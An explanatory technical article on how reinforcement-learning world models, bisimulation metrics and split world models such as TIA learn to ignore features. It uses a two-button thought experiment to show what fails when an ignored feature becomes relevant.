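# When a feature that a world model has learned to ignore starts to matter

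## What does it mean for an agent to ignore a feature?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive after each action. Observations usually contain far more information than the task needs, so several methods train the world model to keep what is relevant to reward and drop or set aside the rest. This task filter makes the agent robust to distracting detail, such as a moving background. But if the rules change and a dropped feature starts to determine the outcome, the agent may fail in ways its model cannot explain, or it may not detect the change at all.

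Filtering out irrelevant features leaves more of a world model's capacity for the task. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, trained Dreamer, an agent that learns its behaviour inside a world model, to make a simulated cheetah run. They tested world models of half, normal and double size, each with a plain background and a visually complex one. Model size hardly affected performance with the plain background. Performance was much worse with the complex background, but improved as the model got larger. The task required exactly the same information in both cases, so the larger models were using their extra capacity to represent the background.

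### States, actions and rewards

The standard description of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent takes an action a in a state s, receives a numerical reward r and arrives in a new state s′. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the environment completely with a single function, p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state and reward. This works only if the state has the Markov property, meaning that it includes everything about the past that affects the future.

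A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the discounted sum of future rewards:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

When γ is 0, the agent maximises only the next reward, and as γ approaches 1, it gives more weight to later rewards. If each action affects only the next reward, the agent can maximise its return by maximising each reward separately.

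The same chapter places the computation of reward outside the agent because that computation defines the task. The agent cannot change it at will, but someone else or a change in the world can, and the agent then faces a new task without being told.

### World models and latent states

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) distinguishes the state of the world from the agent's internal state. The simple MDP treats them as one. The agent updates its internal state after every observation, and its policy chooses actions based on that state alone. Textbook examples often assume that the observation reveals the world's state and that the agent's state is identical to it. An agent can ignore a feature of the world only when the two states differ.

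In a world-model agent, an encoder produces the internal state. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes the encoder as compressing a high-dimensional observation, such as a camera image, into a compact latent state that captures task-relevant structure and discards irrelevant detail. A dynamics model then predicts how the latent state will evolve, and a decoder can turn latent states back into observations. Oh warns that researchers use "world model" inconsistently, sometimes for any internal representation with predictive content. Dreamer and its relatives are world models in the older, narrower sense of an explicit model in which the agent can try out actions.

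*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes a concrete design, DreamerV3. Its encoder turns the current image into a latent state, and a recurrent memory carries information from earlier steps. The model uses both to predict the reward, predict whether the episode will continue, and reconstruct the image. It predicts the next latent state from the memory alone, before the next image arrives. The actor, the network that holds the policy, takes the memory and the latent state as input and learns entirely from sequences that the world model generates.

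Prediction error is the difference between what the model predicted and what it then received. DreamerV3 has several such errors, including one for the image, one for the reward and one for the dynamics. The dynamics error measures how far the predicted distribution over latent states is from the one the encoder produces after receiving the new image. Training reduces these errors, but they can also be used to detect change. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026), an agent built on DreamerV3 monitors its dynamics error to detect that its environment has changed. *Before We Adapt* (2026) similarly proposes treating prediction errors as possible evidence that earlier knowledge is no longer sufficient. Both ideas depend on which features the encoder keeps, because the dynamics error compares one latent state with another, and a feature missing from both cannot add to it directly.

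An encoder that drops detail is a learned version of an older idea, state abstraction. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, define an abstraction as a function from the original states to a set of abstract states, so that many originals can share one abstract state. They list five kinds, according to what the grouping must preserve:

- the one-step model of rewards and transitions
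- the value of every action under every policy
- the value of every action under the best policy
- the best action together with its value
- the best action alone

Bisimulation belongs to the first kind. It groups two states together when each action has the same immediate reward in both and the same probability of moving to each group (*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, 2026).

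The choice among the five changes which features count. Walsh and colleagues built a small grid world with four variables: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. Colour sets the penalty for one action, the one that changes the colour. An abstraction that preserves all the best-policy values kept colour and both coordinates. One that preserves the best action and its value kept only the coordinates, and one that preserves the best action alone kept a single coordinate. Standard planning on that last abstraction gave a policy that was suboptimal in the full grid.

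### The two-button machine

The two-button machine is a much smaller world that shows what goes wrong when the rules change. It is a thought experiment, and its numbers are calculated from its rules. Each round, the machine displays a shape (square or circle) and a lamp (red or green), each chosen by an independent fair coin flip. The agent then presses the left or right button. A correct press gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and a wrong press gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1. At first, the shape alone determines the correct button. After the change, a red lamp reverses which button is correct.

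| Shape | Lamp | Correct button before | Correct button after | Expected pay after the change for an agent that keeps its old habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Green | Left | Left | 0.9 |
| Square | Red | Left | Right | 0.1 |
| Circle | Green | Right | Right | 0.9 |
| Circle | Red | Right | Left | 0.1 |

No press affects any later round, so this is the special case above, and the agent need only maximise its reward in the current round. Before the change, an agent that sees only the shape earns 0.9 per round, the most possible. Painting over the lamp would not lower this maximum. After the change, the same agent earns ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5 per round. With the discount factor of 0.997 that Hafner and colleagues use for DreamerV3, its expected return falls from 300 to about 167.

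Practice will not help the agent while its latent state holds only the shape. When the shape is a square, the left button gives a reward of 0.9 under a green lamp and 0.1 under a red one, and the right button gives the reverse. Both buttons average 0.5, and the same is true for circles. Any policy that uses only the shape therefore averages 0.5, the same as choosing at random. An agent that sees only the lamp does no better, but one that sees both can get back to 0.9 once it has learned the new rule.

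The agent gives the same latent state to situations that call for different actions, which is called aliasing. The latent state has enough capacity to avoid this, because one bit is enough for either rule. Under the old rule the bit must separate squares from circles, while under the new rule it must separate green squares and red circles from red squares and green circles. Each new group contains one square and one circle, so the old bit carries no information about which group a situation belongs to.

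### Relevance under a rule

Whether a feature is relevant depends on the rule in force. Under a given rule, a feature is irrelevant if changing it while everything else stays fixed affects neither the expected reward of any action nor the probabilities of the relevant features' next values. The lamp is irrelevant before the rule changes, which makes it a distractor. It is relevant afterwards, because switching it from green to red then cuts the expected reward for pressing left on a square from 0.9 to 0.1. The lamp itself and the encoder are the same in both periods.

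In everyday examples, whether a feature can be ignored also depends on the task. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) describes grouping observations of a room by the locations and soil levels of its dishes, ignoring the wallpaper. This grouping is suitable for washing up but useless to a decorator. *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person opening a curtain to let in as much sunlight as possible. The curtain matters, but a distant plane and a bird that the movement scares away do not. These judgements are explicitly relative to the goal of letting in light. If the person wanted to watch the bird instead, the bird would matter most.

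The weather in this example shows that the word "relevant" is ambiguous. It affects how much light comes in, and therefore the reward, but opening the curtain is the best plan whatever the sky looks like. A feature can also matter for choosing an action without being needed to predict the reward. Fu and colleagues, who call a feature relevant if the agent needs it to predict the optimal action, give the example of a simulated humanoid that earns reward for moving forward. Its centre of mass is enough to predict the reward, but choosing an action may require the pose of the whole body. A filter trained to predict immediate reward can therefore keep different things from the same scene than a filter trained to support good action. In the lamp's case, a relevance change is a change of rules after which a former distractor affects either the reward or the best action.

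A filter learned from several tasks covers more rules than one learned from a single task, but its coverage is still limited. Walsh and colleagues propose an algorithm that solves a sample of source tasks and marks a feature as relevant for future tasks if any source task needed it. They caution that if the source tasks are few or the target task is rare, the chosen features may not be enough for the best policy. An agent whose source tasks all ran under the machine's old rule would never mark the lamp as relevant. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* develops abstractions with a guarantee that holds over a distribution of tasks, so the guarantee does not cover a rule from outside that distribution.

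### Three kinds of relevance change

The reversal in the two-button machine changes the reward rule so that reward depends on a feature it did not depend on before. Split world models sort features into a task part and a distractor part, on the assumption that this will not happen. Fu and colleagues stipulate that the task part fully determines the reward and that the distractor part carries no information about it.

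A feature can also become relevant through the dynamics, when it starts to affect how relevant things move. Fu and colleagues assume that the relevant and irrelevant parts of the world evolve independently, like the cars on a road and the leaves flickering in the wind. If the leaves fall and make the road slippery, the assumption fails, although the driver's reward rule stays the same. Such a change does not always reduce the agent's reward. Suppose that the lamp in the machine came to determine the shape of the next round. The agent sees each shape before it presses, so it would lose no reward. Because the lamp itself behaves like a fair coin, a 50:50 forecast of the next shape would also remain as accurate as before for an agent without access to the lamp. On the slippery road, however, the driver must brake before the skid begins, so ignoring the leaves leads to a large loss of reward.

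In the remaining case, the feature signals an opportunity that the agent has never tried. Suppose that pressing both buttons at once starts to pay 1 with certainty whenever the lamp is red, while single presses pay as before. The agent keeps earning 0.9 per round, although it could average 0.95 by earning 0.9 on green rounds and 1 on red ones. This is also a change in the reward rule, but the agent doesn't experience it, because everything it does pays the same as before.

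### Three degrees of ignoring

An agent whose presses never depend on the lamp may still contain information about it. An agent ignores the lamp most thoroughly when its latent state contains no such information. The encoder then gives red and green rounds the same code, as an ideal bisimulation filter would under the old rule, so no later component can distinguish them.

In a milder form of ignoring, the agent stores information about the lamp but doesn't pass it to its policy. Fu and colleagues train one model for the task and another, the distractor branch, for distractors. The two models reconstruct the image together, but the policy receives only the task model's state. The denoised MDPs of Wang and colleagues also have latent variables for the noise, and their policy uses only the latent variable that excludes it.

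In the mildest form, the agent stores a feature but does not use it. Dreamer's reconstruction loss favours this form because, as *MuDreamer* (2024) explains, it forces all information about the observation to pass through the model's hidden state. The actor reads that state, so the lamp's colour can reach it, but training under the old rule did not reward the actor for responding to the colour. It is less certain how reliably reconstruction preserves a small lamp. Fu and colleagues found that, with video playing in the background, Dreamer used its capacity on the video and failed to capture the outline of the body it was meant to control. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares DreamerV3 with two variants that replace image reconstruction with targets in the encoder's own output, so a Dreamer agent no longer necessarily has a decoder that must redraw the lamp.

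Agents that ignore the lamp in these different ways earn the same reward, 0.9 under the old rule and an expected 0.5 in the first round under the new one. A researcher could distinguish them by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the lamp's colour from the agent's internal states. If the encoder has dropped the lamp, the probe will be right only half the time. If the model is cleanly split, the probe will succeed on the distractor branch and fail on the part that feeds the policy. If the lamp is stored but unused, the probe will succeed on the policy's input. The agents also need different repairs. An agent that has dropped the lamp must retrain its encoder, and one with a split model must connect the distractor branch to the reward predictor and the policy. If the colour already reaches both, the agent only has to learn the new rule.

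## How does bisimulation decide what to ignore?

Bisimulation treats two states as the same if no sequence of actions could reveal a difference in reward between them. Red and green rounds of the two-button machine are therefore the same under the old rule but different under the new one. Whether bisimulation still ignores the lamp after the change depends on which version is used. An exact calculation that covers both buttons separates red from green at once, but a practical version based only on the agent's own behaviour may continue to merge them.

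### The relation and the metric

Written as equations, the bisimulation relation requires the following of any two states s and t in the same group, for every action a and every group G:

R(s, a) = R(t, a)

P(G | s, a) = P(G | t, a)

Here R is the expected reward, and P(G | s, a) is the probability that the next state belongs to G. The definition is recursive because the condition for belonging to a group refers to the groups themselves. Under the old rule, the machine's groups are squares and circles. The new rule groups green squares with red circles, and red squares with green circles.

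The relation is all or nothing. If a red lamp merely lowered the chance of a payout from 0.9 to 0.899, red and green squares would fall into separate groups, just as they do after a full reversal. A bisimulation metric replaces the groups with a distance, which is small when the difference in behaviour is small. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, give it in this form:

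d(s, t) = maxₐ [ (1 − c)·|R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c·W₁(P(·|s, a), P(·|t, a)) ]

The constant c, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much the future counts relative to the immediate reward. Because of the maximum, one action that distinguishes two states is enough to separate them.

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, between the two distributions over next states. Each distribution can be pictured as piles of earth, one on each possible next state, with the size of each pile equal to that state's probability. Moving earth takes work equal to the amount moved times the distance it travels, and W₁ is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other. The distance travelled is measured by d itself, so for a finite set of states, one can compute d by starting with every distance at zero and applying the formula repeatedly until the values converge.

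In the two-button machine each round is independent of the last, so the two sets of piles are always identical, no earth has to move, and only the reward gap remains. The distances from a green square are:

| Compared state | Distance before the change | Distance after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | 0 | 0.8(1 − c) |
| Green circle | 0.8(1 − c) | 0.8(1 − c) |
| Red circle | 0.8(1 − c) | 0 |

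The future term matters in the variant where the lamp determines the next round's shape (red leads to a square, green to a circle) and the reward rule is unchanged. Red and green squares still give the same immediate reward, but all the probability mass must move from squares to circles, over a distance of 0.8(1 − c). The two states are therefore 0.8c(1 − c) apart. An exact bisimulation encoder would keep the lamp here, although the agent loses no reward without it, because bisimulation preserves everything that predicts reward, whether or not the best policy needs it.

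Zhang and colleagues also bound the loss in value from merging states that are not quite identical. If the encoder merges states within a neighbourhood of radius ε, the best value in the merged problem differs from the true best value by at most 2ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − c)). For a code that contains only the shape, ε is zero under the old rule, so merging loses no value, but this guarantee holds only for the rule under which the distances were correct. After the change, the same code merges states that are 0.8(1 − c) apart, and the bound rises to 0.8 / (1 − γ), which is 80 with the discount factor of 0.99 used in their experiments. The actual loss is 0.4 per round, or 40 in total.

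### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Exact bisimulation distances are impractical to compute for camera images. Zhang and colleagues instead train an encoder so that the distance between two latent states approximates the bisimulation distance between the two observations. They call the method Deep Bisimulation for Control, or DBC. It repeats five steps:

1. The agent encodes its observation as a latent state z, chooses an action from z, and stores the observation, action, reward and next observation in a replay buffer.
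2. It draws a batch of stored steps and shuffles a copy of the batch, which gives each step i a random partner j.
3. It updates its policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm in which a critic estimates the value of actions and an actor learns to choose them. The critic's error also adjusts the encoder.
4. It updates the encoder to reduce the bisimulation loss below.
5. It updates a latent dynamics model, which predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action.

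The loss for a pair is

J = ( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γW₂(P̂(·|zᵢ, aᵢ), P̂(·|zⱼ, aⱼ)) )²

The first term is the distance between the two latent states, summed over their coordinates. The other two terms form the target. One is the gap between the rewards the agent received, and the other is the discounted distance between the predicted next latent states. If two images look different but lead to the same rewards and similar futures, the target is small and training pulls their latent states together. The encoder does not have to reconstruct the image, so nothing in the loss pushes it to store clouds or wallpaper.

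The dynamics model P̂ outputs a Gaussian distribution. Zhang and colleagues chose W₂, a variant of the Wasserstein distance, because a short formula gives the distance between two Gaussians from their means and covariances. But *MICo* (2021), which proposes a different distance based on sampling, lists Gaussian transitions among the conditions required for earlier bisimulation losses to learn the metric correctly. DBC uses its dynamics model only to train the encoder, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent could also plan with it.

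The loss differs from the exact metric in two ways that matter for the lamp. It compares the rewards the agent received instead of expected rewards. It also uses the actions the agent took in the two steps, whereas the metric uses whichever action separates the states most.

### Tests with distractors

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on nine simulated control tasks, with ten random seeds per task and three kinds of background: plain, coloured circles drifting like the particles of an ideal gas, and natural video. SLAC, which learns its latent state by reconstructing images, generally did best with the plain background. DBC's performance stayed about the same when the circles appeared, while the other methods began to decline. With natural video, DBC did substantially better than the alternatives. In a separate test, they trained the agent with the circles and evaluated it with video, and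 the encoder continued to ignore the background.

When Zhang and colleagues averaged ten images with neighbouring latent codes, the robot's body came out sharp and the backgrounds blurred together. The images therefore showed the same posture against different backgrounds, which indicates that the encoder had dropped the background.

They also built a highway-driving task in the CARLA simulator, with five roof cameras that together gave a 300-degree view. The reward was progress along the road minus penalties for collisions and steering. The comparison included plain SAC and DeepMDP, an earlier method that trains a latent state to predict rewards and its own next value. After 100,000 training steps, averaged over 100 episodes, the results were:

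| Measure | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (at 100 m) | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Distance driven | 123.2 m | 106.7 m | 179.0 m |
| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |
| Average steering | 16.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |

DBC drove farthest, but DeepMDP's crashes were less severe. The learning curves come from only three seeds, so the ranking is less certain than in the control tasks.

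It is also unclear how much of this robustness comes from the metric. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared five metric-learning methods, including DBC, with SAC and DeepMDP in 370 task configurations. It measured reward and how well each encoder filtered out noise. SAC and DeepMDP performed surprisingly well, and grayscale video backgrounds, a common distractor in earlier work, added little difficulty. The published code for DBC also trains the encoder to predict rewards and its own next latent state, as DeepMDP does. When Luo and colleagues isolated the metric loss from these objectives, it contributed only marginally to filtering.

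The distractors stay irrelevant in all of these tests. Luo and colleagues define noise as something that evolves independently of the task and never affects the reward, so a high score means the encoder has learned to discard it.

### Which new tasks can the encoder serve?

Zhang and colleagues state in their theorem on task generalisation that a bisimulation encoder's latent state encodes information about every causal ancestor of the reward. A causal ancestor is any variable that affects the reward, either directly or through other variables. If the reward depends on a robot's speed and the speed depends on its joint angles, then speed and joint angles are both ancestors. They conclude that the encoder will also work for a new reward function whose causal ancestors are all among those of the original reward.

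In the paper's example, an encoder that has learned from walking will probably also work for running, which depends on the same body. It will not work for picking up objects, because the objects probably had no effect on the reward for walking, so the encoder will have ignored them.

They tested the favourable case. They trained an encoder on a simulated walker rewarded for walking, froze the encoder, and then trained new policies for standing and running, using ten seeds and the drifting-circle background. The agents learned both tasks from the old representation. The rewards for standing and running depend on the posture and motion of the same body, so neither task needed information that training on walking would have led the encoder to discard.

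Neither the theorem nor the test covers a lamp that starts to affect the reward. Under the old rule, shape is the reward's only ancestor among the observed features. The new rule adds an arrow from the lamp, so the ancestors are now shape and lamp, which is not a subset of shape alone. Zhang and colleagues also show that the encoder is robust to interventions on distractors, such as turning day into night. In the machine, that corresponds to switching the lamp from red to green while the old rule still holds, not to changing what the lamp causes.

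The code is not always sufficient after a change, even if the new ancestors are a subset of the old ones. Suppose an agent learns the machine under the new rule, and the rule then reverts to shape alone. Shape is now the only ancestor, and it was also an ancestor before. But an exact bisimulation encoder would have kept only a single bit, which separates green squares and red circles from the other two states. That bit is as useless after this change as the shape bit was after the original one, and an agent with this code would average 0.5. The proof of the theorem shows that changing an ancestor can move a state to a non-zero distance from where it was. That is true of shape here, but it doesn't mean that shape can be recovered from the code.

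A broader guarantee requires a different kind of training. *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares pairs of states and goals, and derives an abstraction that suffices for any reward that depends only on the state. This guarantee doesn't cover the machine, because its reward also depends on the button.

### When the distance depends on the policy

DBC compares only the actions the agent takes, so it approximates an on-policy bisimulation metric. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, define this metric for a fixed policy π as

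d_π(s, t) = |r_π(s) − r_π(t)| + γW₁(P_π(·|s), P_π(·|t))

where r_π(s) is the average reward in state s when the policy chooses the action, and P_π is the corresponding distribution over next states. This avoids a search over all actions, which is hard when actions are continuous. It also means that two states can be at distance zero because the agent happens to earn the same in both.

The machine makes this problem visible. Under a random policy, every state pays ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5 on average, with the old rule or the new one. The distance between any two states is therefore zero, and the lamp remains invisible to the metric even after it has become decisive. The result depends on how the agent behaves, as these on-policy distances from a green square show:

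| Rule and policy | Red square | Green circle | Red circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule, best policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New rule, old habit | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| New rule, random presses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New rule, best policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even before the change, the on-policy metric of the best policy merges squares with circles, because the agent earns 0.9 in both by pressing a different button in each. Zhang and colleagues prove that the on-policy metric converges to the best policy's metric if the policy keeps improving. In the machine, this limit would place all four states at a single point. Their proof about causal ancestors uses the metric that takes the maximum over actions, so it does not apply to this limit.

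If the agent keeps its old habit after the change, the metric separates the lamp colours but not the shapes. This separation shrinks as the agent's choices become more random. If the agent presses its old button with probability p, green and red squares are 0.8·|2p − 1| apart, which is 0.8 when p is 1, 0.24 when p is 0.65, and 0 when p is 0.5. SAC is likely to push p towards 0.5, because it adds a bonus for random behaviour and an agent that sees only the shape now has no reason to prefer either button. The distance that could have revealed the lamp colour would then shrink towards 0.

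The opposite mistake, keeping an irrelevant feature, is also possible. Luo and colleagues prove that the on-policy metric removes noise if the policy does not respond to it. Suppose that early in training, under the old rule, an agent presses the correct button on green rounds and a random one on red rounds. It would earn 0.9 on green and 0.5 on red, and the metric would separate the colours by 0.4 even though the lamp does not affect the reward for any button.

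### Averages and single rewards

DBC's loss uses single rewards, so the averages above do not fully describe the encoder's training signal. Suppose the agent keeps its old habit after the change, and the loss compares two separate rounds with the same shape. If the lamps differ, one round gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, so the two rewards differ with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the lamps match, the rewards differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

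The next-state term is zero for an accurate dynamics model, so the squared loss pulls red and green squares towards a distance of 0.82, while pairs with matching lamps have an average target of 0.18. An encoder that continues to train could use this difference as evidence about the lamp. Under the old rule, the rewards differ in 18% of pairs whatever the lamps show, so the targets provide no such evidence.

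Using single rewards does not solve the random-policy problem. If the agent presses at random, every round has a one-half chance of a reward, so the rewards differ in half of all pairs of rounds, whether or not the lamps match. The information is still in the record of which button the agent pressed. Under unlike lamps, rewards differ 82% of the time when both rounds used the same button and 18% when they used different buttons. A loss that compares states without regard to the buttons averages the two figures to 50%.

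DBC's other objectives do depend on which button the agent presses. Under the new rule, the reward for pressing left on a square depends on whether the lamp is red, so the reward predictor and the critic both need that information. These objectives can therefore push the encoder to represent the lamp even when the agent presses at random. They also explain how DBC could learn the shape in the first place. The metric can't explain this, because the on-policy distance between a square and a circle is zero under both random presses and the best policy. If an actual DBC agent recovered the lamp, the metric might have contributed little, which would fit the finding of Luo and colleagues that the metric adds little by itself.

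### Repairs for sparse rewards

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong studied the same weakness in tasks where the agent rarely receives any reward. They proved that no on-policy distance can exceed a constant times the largest difference between the average rewards of two states. If the agent receives no reward in any state early in training, all distances are zero and the encoder may map every observation to the same code, which leaves the policy with no information for finding the reward. They also identified the opposite failure, in which the dynamics model predicts ever larger latent states and the distances grow without limit.

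They propose three remedies:

- a limit on the size of latent states, which stops the runaway growth
- an intrinsic reward, which pays the agent for reaching states that its dynamics model predicts badly
- an inverse dynamics model, which must infer the agent's action from two successive latent states and so gives the encoder a reason to keep what the agent can control

One test of the repairs used a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. Only 1% of the usual range of angles earned a reward, and random numbers were added to the observation as distractors. SAC solved the task without the distractors but failed with them. DBC struggled in both cases, while a version with the size limit and intrinsic reward succeeded in both. In a harder task, driving a car up a mountain with rare rewards, every method without intrinsic reward scored near zero. DBC with intrinsic reward but no size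 limit was unstable and also failed. On a camera-based pole task with rare rewards and video in the background, the original DBC made no progress, while the repaired version learned.

These remedies keep the code from collapsing, but none of them specifically preserves the lamp. A press never affects the next shape or lamp, so the average intrinsic reward is the same in all four states. The inverse model may keep the shape, because the agent's press depends on it, but under the old habit the lamp and the press don't affect each other. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong say that aspects of the observation the agent cannot influence "are naturally ignored", and they consider this an advantage. They also warn that removing information the agent considers unrelated to its task could lead to unsafe decisions in unfamiliar situations.

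A more recent remedy changes the reward term. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict a distribution over rewards, and measures the gap between samples from the predicted distributions. These always have some spread, so the gap stays positive even where the agent has received no reward. Predicted rewards worked better than real ones on most of the three robotic manipulation tasks used to compare them.

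If the encoder has dropped the lamp, the change could remove useful evidence. The predictor takes the latent state as input, so it would predict the same distribution of rewards for red and green squares after the same press. The distance target would then lose the gap between the real rewards, 82% against 18%. But the predictor is still trained on real rewards, and Liang and colleagues include its error in the objective for the representation, so the encoder could learn to represent the lamp again.

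### The 2025 revision of the reward gap

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, address the averaging directly. The on-policy metric first averages the rewards in each state and then takes the difference. They reverse the order by taking the difference for each pair of actions and then averaging. The revised gap is never smaller than the original. They also define a distance G between state–action pairs:

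G((s, a), (t, b)) = |R(s, a) − R(t, b)| + γ·E[U(s′, t′)]

Here E is an average over the next states s′ and t′. The distance between two states, U(s, t), is the average of G over the actions the policy would choose in each state.

In their motivating example, two states have the same average reward, but the policy takes different actions in them. The on-policy distance between the states is 0, and the revised distance is positive. They give the revised distance as 2 / ((2 − γ)(4 − γ)), but the rewards in the example give twice that value, because the derivation uses a reward of ½ where the example specifies 1. However, the same formula gives the same value for the distance between one of the states and itself, so U does not distinguish the two states.

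The lamp shows the same pattern. Under the new rule and a random policy, the revised reward gap between a green and a red square is 0.8 when the agent presses the same button in both and 0 when it presses different buttons, for an average of 0.4. For two green squares, the gap is 0 with the same button and 0.8 with different buttons, which also averages 0.4. Averaging after the subtraction makes the distance positive, but the distance still doesn't depend on the lamp.

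G is the useful part of the revision. The expected reward for pressing left differs by 0.8 between a green square and a red square, and by 0 between two green squares. The future term is the same in both comparisons. Zhang, Wang and colleagues train on G, using a second encoder that combines the latent state with the action. To match these distances, the latent state must encode the lamp, even if the agent presses at random. Their design therefore restores the information that the on-policy metric averages away, as long as the agent keeps trying actions whose rewards depend on the lamp.

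They tested the revision by substituting it into two existing metric-learning methods, MICo and SimSR, both built on the image-based agent DrQ-v2. On nine control tasks with three seeds each, both original methods did worse than DrQ-v2 alone on seven tasks. With the revision, MICo beat DrQ-v2 on eight tasks and SimSR on all nine. On Reacher Hard, SimSR's average return rose from 95 to 857. The revision also lets the balance between immediate and future differences adjust during training. In a separate test on three tasks, removing either this adjustment or the state–action encoder generally reduced performance. The advantage for the lamp follows from the design, but the experiments did not test it, because they used the standard tasks without added distractors or a change in the reward rule.

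## How do split world models set irrelevant features aside?

Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC) hides the lamp from the policy by giving red and green rounds the same code. A split world model stores the lamp, but in a part of its latent state that the policy cannot read. Fu and colleagues arrived at this design because of problems with the usual training signals. Reconstructing the image fills the latent state with everything in view, while predicting the reward can leave out things the agent needs to act. Adding the two losses together does not solve this, since Dreamer trains on such a sum and still stores the background. Fu and colleagues therefore kept reconstruction and trained a second model to store the background.

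### Task informed abstractions

The task informed abstractions (TIA) method trains two world models on the same images and actions, a task model with latent state s⁺ and a distractor model with latent state s⁻. Each has its own recurrent memory and image decoder.

The task model must predict the reward from s⁺, which draws reward-related features into that state. The two models also reconstruct the image together. Each decodes a full image of its own, ô⁺ or ô⁻, and a small network turns the decoders' outputs into a mask M, which has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The combined image is

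ô = M·ô⁺ + (1 − M)·ô⁻

Each pixel comes from the task model where M is close to 1 and from the distractor model where M is close to 0. The task model therefore needs no capacity for pixels that the distractor model draws well.

An adversarial loss keeps information about the reward out of the distractor model's state, s⁻. A separate predictor learns to predict the reward from s⁻, and the distractor model learns to make those predictions fail. The predictor is updated several times per training step so that it stays good at predicting the reward as s⁻ changes. The loss therefore penalizes the distractor model for storing any feature in s⁻ that helps the predictor.

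These losses alone have a trivial solution in which the distractor model stores nothing. It then contains no information about the reward, and the task model can reconstruct the whole image on its own. Fu and colleagues therefore add another decoder, which must reconstruct the complete image from s⁻ alone. This trains the distractor model to store as much of the image as the adversarial loss allows.

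The policy learns from sequences that the task model generates and reads only s⁺, so the distractor branch has no influence on action.

Two weights, one on the adversarial loss and one on the extra reconstruction loss, determine how features are divided between the task model and the distractor model. If the distractor model captures the whole image, including the robot, the policy receives no useful information and acts almost at random. Its rewards are then close to random too, so the adversarial loss cannot separate out the features that the distractor model should drop, and training makes no progress. If the task model captures the whole image instead, TIA reduces to a smaller Dreamer. Fu and colleagues used one pair of weights for all their Atari games but had to choose them separately for the simulated robots.

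### TIA against video backgrounds

In the capacity experiment, model size affected Dreamer's performance mainly when a video played behind the cheetah, covering 83% of the pixels. When Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with TIA, it beat Dreamer at all three sizes. They matched the total number of parameters, so each of TIA's two models was half as large as Dreamer's single model. Separating the background therefore helped even though it left less capacity for the task.

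Dreamer also did worse when the environment drew on fewer videos, possibly because a small collection is easier to memorise. This supports the idea that Dreamer used its capacity on the video.

Both agents trained with videos of driving cars in the background and were then tested with videos of people walking dogs. The highest possible return on these tasks is 1,000.

| Task | Dreamer, driving | TIA, driving | Dreamer, dog walking | TIA, dog walking |
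|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Stand | 184 | 596 | 186 | 629 |
| Walker Run | 520 | 625 | 531 | 645 |
| Cheetah Run | 326 | 557 | 313 | 557 |

Dreamer scored 876 on Cheetah Run when it trained and ran with a plain background. The main comparison between TIA and Dreamer used five random seeds, and results varied widely between runs. The difference had a p-value of 0.014 for the hopper, 0.052 for the walker and 0.061 for the cheetah, so only the hopper result is significant at the usual 5% level. With a collection of only 16 videos, the variance shrank and TIA's advantage on the cheetah became clear.

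TIA also did much better than DreamerV2 on three of six Atari games, where the distracting details were already part of the game rather than added by the researchers.

Changing from one kind of natural video to another did no harm, but changing from white noise to natural video did. TIA agents trained against white noise scored 734 on Cheetah Run with white noise and 310 with natural videos. Fu and colleagues note that TIA learns what is relevant only during training and cannot revise it at test time. Their warning was about unfamiliar backgrounds, but it applies more strongly when the background stays the same and its relevance changes.

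### Features that matter only in combination

TIA assumes that s⁺ determines the reward and that s⁻ contains no information about it. To check the second assumption, Fu and colleagues measured how well the adversarial predictor could predict the reward from s⁻. Its error followed that of a predictor that always outputs the average reward, while the task model's error stayed close to the minimum.

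This check can miss a feature that affects the reward only in combination with something else. Suppose the distractor model stores the lamp and the task model stores the shape. Both conditions hold under the old rule. Under the new rule, the first condition fails because shape and button no longer determine the expected reward, but the second can still hold. If the agent presses buttons at random, it is rewarded half the time whether the lamp is red or green. Knowing which button it pressed doesn't improve the prediction, because the correct button also depends on the shape. The adversarial predictor therefore can't use the lamp to predict the reward, so the adversarial loss doesn't push the lamp out of the distractor model.

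If the agent keeps its old habit, the lamp's colour alone helps predict reward, because green rounds are rewarded 90% of the time and red ones 10%. The colour then carries 0.53 bits of information about each reward, and continued training would move the colour out of the distractor model.

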